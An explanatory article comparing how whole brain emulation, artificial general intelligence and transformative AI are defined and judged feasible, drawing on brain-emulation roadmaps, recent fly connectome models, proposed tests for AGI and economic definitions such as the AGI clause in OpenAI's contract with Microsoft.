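# How whole brain emulation, AGI and transformative AI are defined, and how feasible each is

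## Three ways to say what counts as very capable AI

Whole brain emulation, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative artificial intelligence (AI) are three milestones that researchers use when forecasting AI progress. A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a brain's inner workings and so behaves as that brain would. AGI is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

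The terms have separate histories. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford University, set out a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). The newest term is "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016) used in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to explain which kind of future AI most concerned Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

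People often use such terms interchangeably in everyday discussion, but the choice of term can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task and when labour would be fully automated. The two events sound nearly alike, but the median estimates were 69 years apart.

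### Why a forecast needs an operational definition

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, checked how many old long-range forecasts had come true, and often could not tell. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to progress by 2000 from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. By the chess standard, the forecast came true in 1997, when a computer beat the world champion. If a high-IQ machine has to do the range of things a high-IQ person does, the forecast failed badly.

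Anyone could have checked this version of the prediction in January 2001: "By 31 December 2000, a single computer program will beat the median score of 1,000 adults on an IQ test that its makers have never seen, under the same time limit, with independent examiners marking both." It contains an operational definition, meaning one based on an observation or test that would settle whether the thing defined has arrived. Forecasters also use the terms "resolution criteria" and "operationalization", which *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) treats as names for the same thing.

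Even a precisely worded forecast can't be checked if nobody collects the data. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The available sources disagreed, and one of them counted people from age 15. Forecasters also have to attach a probability to each prediction, because someone who gets half their predictions right has done well if they claimed 50% confidence in each, but terribly if they claimed 90%.

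Making a forecast this precise can narrow its meaning. In the IQ example, the rewritten forecast is about a program that is good at an IQ test, which is probably less than the forecasters of 1964 had in mind. Chess raises the same problem. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes three AI pioneers who wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess programs eventually became better than every human player, but they could do nothing else. If those pioneers had made chess their operational definition of human-level intelligence, they could have scored their forecast easily but would have learned very little from the result.

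Alan Turing's test has a similar weakness. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge tries to tell from typed conversation which of two players is the machine. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that modern language models pass some versions of the game, and that in practice it often reveals how easily people are fooled. A definition can therefore be easy to check without measuring what it was meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the dates on public forecasting platforms too early for anyone with a broader idea of AGI, because the platforms need narrow, verifiable events, which are easier to bring about.

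### Inner workings, abilities and effects

The three milestones differ in where an observer would have to look.

Whole brain emulation is defined by what happens inside the system as well as by how it behaves. A brain consists largely of neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes its signal to the next. Synapses far outnumber neurons. Researchers have found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. An emulation has to reproduce the activity of such a network, not just imitate the resulting behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model may copy the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory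 that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. The definition also doesn't require an emulation to be useful, so a faithful emulation of a mouse brain would qualify even though it could not read.

AGI is defined the opposite way, by what a system can do. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose several principles for defining it, two of which also distinguish it from the other milestones. The first is to focus on capabilities rather than processes, so a system that can do what people do qualifies even if nothing inside it resembles a brain and it isn't conscious. The second is to focus on potential rather than deployment, so a system that could do the work counts as AGI even if law, ethics or public opinion prevents it from ever being used.

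The usual evidence for a capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, list what a benchmark needs for its scores to support a claim about general intelligence. The tasks should be secret, so that a system can't score well by repeating answers it has already seen. An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. A broad sample of adults should also take the same test under the same conditions, because calling a system "human-level" means little without a measure of human performance. They conclude that existing benchmarks don't meet these requirements, with especially large gaps in learning, attention and social understanding.

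Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Karnofsky's definition requires AI to bring about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, but it doesn't specify what kind of AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) notes that the term is appealing partly because some kinds of AI might transform society without having human-level cognitive abilities.

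Suppose a company builds a program that can do any office job as well as a skilled person, but keeps it in-house for two years. Under most definitions, the program would be AGI as soon as it was finished. It would not yet be transformative AI, because it would not have changed the wider world, and it might never do so. It would be a whole brain emulation only if the engineers had built it by copying a brain.

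Sarma and colleagues make a related distinction between three moments: when a capability first exists, when people put it to wide use, and when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. They observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. The scheme has no category for emulation because it follows a technology from the laboratory into the economy without considering how the machine works inside.

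### Other ways to sort the definitions

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It sorts them into four groups: the form the AI would take, the pathway to building it, its impact on society, and particular critical capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack or at automating research. Transformative AI falls under impact, and whole brain emulation falls under pathway, along with scaling up today's models and imitating evolution. AGI falls mainly under form, although nearly all the AGI definitions the review lists describe what the system can do.

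The four groups therefore do not line up with the three thresholds, and the most important difference is where emulation is placed. As a pathway, emulation is one of many routes to AGI, and an emulated fly or mouse is a step along the way. But many of the scientists Zanichelli and colleagues have in mind want a faithful model for its own sake, to learn how memory and perception arise or to test treatments for brain disease. Treating emulation as a separate threshold allows for that goal and leaves open whether AGI might come first by another route.

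Definitions of AGI fall into more than one group. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the Institute for Law & AI classifies that definition as one based on impact. Morris and colleagues would object to any reading of it that required the systems to be deployed and earning money. A forecast of AGI can therefore be about ability or economic change, depending on which definition the forecaster uses.

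Some policymakers avoid both by defining advanced AI through its ingredients, above all computing power. The usual unit of computing speed is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second, one operation being a single sum or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s, and a whole mouse brain around 100 trillion, which a single advanced chip can already supply. (Without the "/s", FLOP usually counts operations in total, as in a proposal to regulate any model whose training took more than 10^26 of them.)

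This kind of threshold is attractive because operations are easy to count, but they are a poor guide to ability. Sarma and colleagues object that the same amount of computing can produce systems of very different capability, and that developers can game a fixed limit. The Institute for Law & AI cites a cautionary example from the 1990s, when United States export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million operations per second. Officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade because ordinary computers kept getting faster.

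Superintelligence is a capability threshold like AGI, but well above it, and none of the three milestones requires it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at a system more capable than large organisations of humans, whereas AGI only has to match people.

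### Four questions inside "how feasible is it?"

People who agree on every fact about brain emulation can still disagree about whether it is feasible, because "feasible" can refer to at least four questions.

One question is whether each technology is possible in principle. The human brain is a physical object that already does everything on the list for AGI, so no law of nature forbids AGI, though this alone does not show that a digital computer could do the same. For emulation, the doubt is about how much detail a copy needs. Neurons and synapses might be enough, or the copy might also need individual molecules and their shapes, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle this. The two earlier revolutions are a partial precedent for transformative AI because they show that technology can remake an economy, but they cannot show that AI will.

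The natural way to describe how much work remains is to list the unfinished tasks. For whole brain emulation, that list is incomplete because nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy has to include. The list for AGI is also incomplete wherever researchers disagree about which abilities today's systems lack.

When a milestone is likely to arrive depends on how much work is left and how many people are doing it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. By contrast, according to Genewein and colleagues, many of the largest AI organisations aim to reach human-level AGI in the coming decade. Two equally difficult projects with such different resources would arrive at very different times, so a late expected date for emulation is weak evidence that it is the harder problem.

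People often forget to ask whether anyone could tell that very capable AI had arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checked the claim against five families of definition. Only the definitions that score task performance supported it. Those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing workers. The individual verdicts deserve little weight, because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and the systems have improved a good deal since. The disagreement between definitions is harder to dismiss, because a test of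 learning speed and a count of replaced workers will still measure different things as models improve.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field of brain emulation lacks standard criteria for judging whether a model of a brain is a good one. "Whole" had no agreed meaning either, so they set their own threshold of at least 90% of the neurons in the brain being copied. Secrecy is a further obstacle for AGI, since the first system to qualify will probably exist inside the company that built it before anyone outside can examine it. The effects of transformative AI would be far harder to hide, but statistics on output and employment appear only after the period they cover, and economists might need years of them to distinguish an economic revolution from a temporary boom.

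## What counts as a whole brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) adopted their definition of brain emulation from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which borrowed the word "emulation" from computing. A laptop can run a game written for a 1990s console if a program on the laptop reproduces what the console's processor and memory did at each step. The program can ignore the electrical behaviour of the console's circuits, because the game depends only on the stored bits and how they change. A brain emulation would work the same way, starting from a detailed scan of a particular brain.

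### Same outputs or same update rule

A footnote in the roadmap makes this exact. Suppose a brain is in state x(t) at time t. An update rule f combines that state with the current input I to give the next state, and an output rule g turns the state into behaviour:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. (The footnote requires even a simulation's states to stay close to the brain's. Zanichelli and colleagues drop that condition and ask a simulation only for matching outputs.)

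For example, a lamp that lights on every third press of a button needs three internal states, which might be called 0, 1 and 2. A copy with states called A, B and C that follow one another in the same order emulates the lamp, because relabelling the states makes no difference. Another copy might count to six before starting again, and light up on the third and sixth presses. It would respond to the button in the same way, but it only simulates the lamp because its six states can't be matched one to one with the original three.

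Taken literally, the definition would probably rule out every brain emulation. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting state grows until two runs no longer resemble each other, and no scan will be perfect. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so a whole brain very likely is too. But they point out that brains are also noisy and still produce meaningful states, so they suggest a softer criterion, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would still drift away from the original, but only along a path the original might have taken. Two emulations started from the same scan could therefore behave differently without either having failed.

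The softer criterion is more reasonable but harder to check, because an examiner has to know the range of things the brain might have done. Comparing one run of the model with one day of the brain's activity isn't enough.

Some philosophers require more of an emulation than a matching update rule. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate has the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes. An update rule is a mathematical structure, so by this standard an emulation running on an ordinary chip might still be a simulation. This distinction could matter a great deal when asking whether the emulation is conscious, but it matters less for forecasting whether the model's activity and behaviour will match the brain's.

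### From a parts list to a particular person

The roadmap has nine success criteria, numbered 1a to 6c. The first three are preparatory and call for an inventory of the brain's components and how they interact (1a), a complete three-dimensional scan (1b), and a database that combines the two (2). None of these counts as an emulation, because none involves running a simulation of the brain.

A system first counts as an emulation at criterion 3, which requires a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as recognisable waking or deep-sleep states. Criterion 4, for a "species generic" emulation, requires the full range of behaviour and learning ability found in the species. Criterion 5, for an emulation of one individual, requires brain activity that resembles that individual's more than anyone else's, and the emulation must keep most of the individual's memories and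 skills.

Criterion 5 requires different measurements from criterion 4. Researchers could in principle build a generic mouse from data pooled across hundreds of mice, with typical wiring from some and typical firing rates from others. To emulate a particular mouse, they would need to measure the connections that store what that mouse has learned. As a test for animals, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that someone familiar with the animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation.

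Mapping a brain's synapses currently means killing the animal and slicing its brain, so researchers would have to record its behavior first. They could teach a fly to avoid a particular smell, map its brain, and see whether the emulation avoids that smell too. Few existing datasets would support such a test. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it is exceptionally rare to have both wiring and activity data from the same individual.

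The last three criteria concern people. An emulation meets 6a if it can fill a human social role. In the limiting case, people who know the original can't tell whether the original or the emulation is answering them. It meets 6b if it has conscious experiences of the same kind as the original, and 6c if it is a continuation of the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom leave these criteria aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

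Despite its high number, 6a might be easier to pass than criterion 3, because an examiner who only reads the answers can't see how the system produced them. Schons observes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that language models trained on a person's data imitate that person better the more data they receive. With enough letters and recordings, the model trained on someone's diary might fool the diarist's friends. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

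### How much biological detail a copy needs

The formal definition doesn't specify what a "state" includes. It could be a list of active brain regions or the position of every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels of detail, adapted from one that John Fiala presented at their 2007 workshop. From level 4 onward, each level adds detail to the one before.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
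|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in high-level modules, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons and their average activity |
| 4 | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the cell membrane |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
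| 8 | Structural states of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

To build a level 1 model, at the top of the table, someone must already know what each part of the brain computes, which is most of what neuroscience is trying to find out. Near the bottom, the physics is better understood, but the measurements and computing power needed become enormous.

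In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose levels 4 to 6. Fiala reasoned that a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably needs detail down to about level 6 to include everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and randomness at the synapse contribute to the brain's computations. Others thought that individuality required level 5. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. The roadmap names only thirteen participants, so the result is best treated as a record of informed guesses.

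Zanichelli and colleagues set a lower limit instead. Their "minimal brain emulation" is the least that a model must have to count as an emulation at all. They grade models on seven dimensions, including wiring, cell types and timing, and mark the required grades in bold. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives the requirements in words. The model has to:

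- cover approximately all the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate map of the synapses
- include a diversity of cell types
- represent each neuron by at least a "point neuron"
- run at the timescale on which neurons fire

A point neuron is a model neuron with no shape that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. It corresponds to level 4 on the older scale. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate emulation. Its faithfulness depends on how well it predicts a real brain, which has to be measured separately.

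The 90% threshold for a "whole" brain has already shifted: the website asks for 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

The minimum requirements for a brain emulation do not include plasticity, the process by which a brain learns and remembers. A human emulation with its synapses frozen at the moment of the scan might recognise a friend and hold a conversation, but it would form no lasting memory of doing so. It could qualify as a minimal brain emulation, and perhaps meet Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion 3, but it would fail criterion 4, which requires the full capacity to learn.

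The formal definition is stricter still, because synapse strengths are part of a brain's state and the brain's update rule changes them. A model with fixed synapse strengths follows a different rule, so it can match the brain only while learning makes no difference. Such a model might be good enough for an experiment on the first second of vision, but not for a copy of a person.

Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, personally prefers a stricter standard. In Schons's guide, a "biologically faithful" emulation needs connections that grow and disappear, interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond) and a virtual body. In the later essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons gives a similar list and says that no existing model has everything on it. A claim to have emulated a brain is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies which of these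 standards the model meets.

### Digital twins of living people

Some researchers start from one person's brain data instead of the wiring. They use it to build a digital twin brain, which the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes as a model that is updated as new measurements arrive. The article reports on a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang, which argues that a twin's fidelity depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure, as well as how many neurons they simulate. Nobody can yet map every synapse in a human brain, so the reviewers propose combining electron microscopy of small regions with statistical maps of cell types and an MRI scan of the individual's whole brain.

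Schons describes an early model along these lines. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, so the team guessed which neuron connected to which. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. The model has enough neurons to be "whole" and is based on a particular person, but it lacks the accurate synaptic map that a minimal emulation needs.

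A twin and an emulation also have to pass different tests. A twin is useful if it tracks what one brain is doing, and it can be corrected whenever it goes wrong, as a weather forecast can. An emulation has to run on its own, and under the softer criterion its behavior may diverge from the original's as long as the original could have behaved that way. A twin could therefore predict a patient's seizures very well without sharing the brain's update rule.

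The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) plans to train a neural network on people's behaviour and on two kinds of brain recording, one precise to about a millimetre and the other to about a millisecond. The network will learn from several people, so it won't be a digital twin of any one of them. It will learn to predict measured activity without starting from a map of the neurons, so it isn't designed to be an emulation. But the researchers' bold hypothesis is that matching all these recordings at once could force the model to capture brain activity in much finer detail, rivalling recordings made inside the skull.

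If they are right, the distinction between simulation and emulation would be less sharp, because enough data about outputs would reveal much about the internal workings. However, Zanichelli and colleagues note that passively recording neurons, even individually, often fails to determine a model's parameters uniquely. Millimetre resolution is also far coarser than single-neuron resolution, as researchers identified about 16,000 cells in one cubic millimetre of human cortex.

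### The fly that was not uploaded

The definitions had their first public test in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, while an animation beside it shows its brain activity. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix* (2026) quotes a statement in which a co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, called the system a "whole-brain emulation".

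The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It says the brain is a model published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, which uses the fly's connectome, the map of its neurons and synapses, and represents each cell as a point neuron. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has over a thousand of them. The software turns this activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", and separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

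Eon's engineers chose the links between neurons and movements by hand. They described the visual activity in the model as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour, and said that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model and made the body groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward. That is a fair objection to the video as evidence, but the case that the model captures something about flies rests on earlier experiments. Before Eon gave the model a body, Shiu's original work predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

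Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. The essay argues that any brain model with some real wiring would then be a partial upload, and the term would not indicate how much of a fly had been copied.

It is harder to say whether the brain model is a minimal emulation. It has real wiring and point neurons, and it runs at the right timescale. Schons puts the 2024 model at over 127,000 neurons, compared with 139,255 in the finished map of the fly's brain. That is about 91%, enough for the original threshold but not the revised one. (Eon puts the model it started from at roughly 140,000, which would pass both.) Cell types are a bigger problem, because the model gives every neuron the same properties and distinguishes mainly between those that excite their neighbours and those that inhibit them. In the 2025 table, that falls below "some cell type diversity". Even on a generous reading,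 the model would be a candidate emulation of a fly's brain, which is much less than an uploaded fly.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike video proves little. The team built a simulated fly body controlled through the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 neurons, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*.

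Signals from the fly's body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, until the legs moved like those of real flies. They did not train the worm's connectome. The chimera, which they called a digital sphinx, walked very realistically.

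All the learning took place in the network between the worm's brain and the fly's legs. The worm's wiring only had to supply activity varied enough for that network to use, and a random set of connections would probably have done as well. Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated this problem in their footnote, which requires that a model's outputs not match merely because of the form of G, the rule that turns inner states into behaviour. In the sphinx, G was the trained network, and it accounted for nearly all of the behaviour.

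The study shows that realistic movement can't establish that a brain model is right when a trained component stands between the brain and the body. It doesn't show that every connectome model is uninformative, and it tested a different design from Eon's, whose links between brain and body were set by hand. A suitable control, which Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested to The Transmitter, would be to replace the connectome with a randomly connected one and see whether the behaviour persists. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. By Warwick's definition it isn't a digital twin either, because no living fly supplies it with new data.

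### What the wiring can do by itself

Eon's model had no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where thousands of neurons turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Researchers led by the Janelia Research Campus, with help from Google, have since released a map that includes it. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the map as a complete wiring diagram of the male fly's brain and central nervous system. By September 2026, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber.

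Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it had been overtrained on a single song and failed on others, which suggests it made little use of what it saw. Some other projects, such as the digital sphinx, put a flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, while others used training to change the connectome's connection strengths. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (February 2026) likewise used the fly's wiring as the architecture for a controller that learned to move a simulated body. Such a model keeps the fly's wiring but not necessarily its update rule.

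Mineault's other reason, which would apply even without any training, is that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Researchers have to guess these or fit them to data. In Shiu's model, the strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error.

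In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues tested how much behaviour a fly's wiring can produce by itself. They modelled 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, kept all the parameters of Shiu's model and trained nothing. Two fixed rules connected the model to a virtual body. One set how smells and approaching objects activated the sensory neurons, and the other turned the activity of leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random inputs and starting conditions, then searched for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas.

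They reached 95% of the sources. The researchers also ran the kind of control that the sphinx had shown to be necessary, shuffling which neurons connected to which while keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The shuffled flies reached 18%. A random walk at the same speed found about 7%, and replaying the original flies' leg commands with the senses switched off found 2%. In this case, the behaviour depended on the fly's own wiring and on feedback from its senses. This is much better evidence than a lifelike video, because a script or a trained controller can't explain the difference between the real and shuffled wiring.

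The same study shows that the model is far from a faithful emulation. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, and only seven met the criteria they had written down beforehand. The escape signal didn't reach the take-off muscles until the researchers added an electrical connection missing from the map. Activating the neuron that turns a real fly to one side made the virtual fly turn the other way.

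The model reproduced memory only partly. Weakening certain synapses, as dopamine does in a real fly during learning, made the model avoid a smell it had previously approached. But with the wiring as mapped, each of two test smells activated 68% of the cells that store smell memories, compared with 5–10% in real flies, so the model could hardly tell the smells apart. It learned about a particular smell only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. They also judged the model against the behavior of flies in general, so even a perfect score would have been evidence only for criterion 4. To meet criterion 5, the model would have to behave like the particular fly whose brain they had mapped.

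## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Most definitions of AGI ignore how a system works inside, but the earliest known one did not. In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud described AI systems that equal or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Morris and colleagues argue that the comparison with the brain has since proved unnecessary, because modern language models perform well without learning the way humans do.

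The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among computer scientists after Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel took it up in 2001. They used it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the name as a reaction to AI research narrowing to single tasks, such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of researchers with more limited goals.

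Legg and Goertzel's wording does not specify which tasks count or which people set the standard. In practice, whether a machine counts as AGI also depends on how much it may cost to run and what test it has to pass.

### Single tests

The simplest way to define AGI is to name one thing that only a generally intelligent machine could do. A 2013 MIRI essay by Luke Muehlhauser lists four such tests, ordered from easiest to hardest as they seemed at the time.

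The easiest test was a version of Turing's game with rules from the Loebner Prize, an annual competition. A program would have to convince half the judges that it was human during a 30-minute conversation that included pictures and sound. The next was the coffee test, in which a robot must enter an average American house, find the coffee and the machine, and work out which buttons to press. The idea came from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever manage it. Goertzel proposed the third test, in which a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as other students do and earn a degree.

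Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the hardest of the tests for artificial general intelligence, the employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to automate economically important jobs completely. They don't have to actually replace the workers, partly because many of today's jobs may disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Muehlhauser suggests listing jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. He admits this is a bit unfair, since no human could pass every exam, but a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train for one job after another.

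None of the four tests limits cost, and their order is less plausible now than when the tests were proposed. A degree consists largely of reading, writing and exams, which suit a language model far better than working in an unfamiliar kitchen does. Robotics researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after a 1988 observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

Muehlhauser used chess to warn that a machine might pass a proposed test for AGI without having general intelligence. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring humanity "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. The pioneers who praised chess in 1958 had been a little more careful. They saw no sign of a trick to it, but allowed that there might be one, a device as unlike human thought as a wheel is unlike a leg. Such a trick did exist,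 and Muehlhauser gives self-driving cars as another example. A researcher in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, but Google made the problem easier by mapping nearly every road in advance. Muehlhauser still leaned towards Nilsson's test, though he expected to replace it within twenty years.

A system is less likely to pass by using a trick if it faces several tests at once. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus chose five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues approve of attaching tasks to a definition, but doubt that passing these five would be enough.

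Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, has since proposed a much harder test. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Passing would be strong evidence of original thought, but failing would mean much less, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. The test would also be hard to run, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and even one modern footnote left in the training data could reveal the answer. As with chess, a system built for theoretical physics might pass and still be useless for office work.

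### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify whether the systems must outperform an average worker or the best one, how much they may cost, or who would check that they do. The definition also considers only work with economic value, and Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined economic value.

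Few employers would replace a worker with a more expensive machine, but few definitions mention cost. One that does comes from a survey of AI researchers that Aguilera Briones cites, which asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A program that drafted contracts better than a lawyer but cost ten times as much would not meet that standard, though it could count towards OpenAI's definition.

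METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects lasting months. This definition is more precise than the charter's about which work counts and which humans the AI is compared with, but neither mentions price.

Some definitions are purely economic. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. He meant this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a narrower idea than AGI. Morris and colleagues worry that a system aiming only at profit might pursue it in harmful ways. METR also lists a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that true AGI would mean economic growth of 10%. This is really a definition of transformative AI, because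 a system can't meet it until it has changed the whole economy.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

For several years, large sums of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became the preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". Their contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the agreement used the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word.

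OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI. Once it did, the new system would fall outside Microsoft's licences (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration, and Microsoft from a late one or none at all. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from it, though that alone doesn't make it false.

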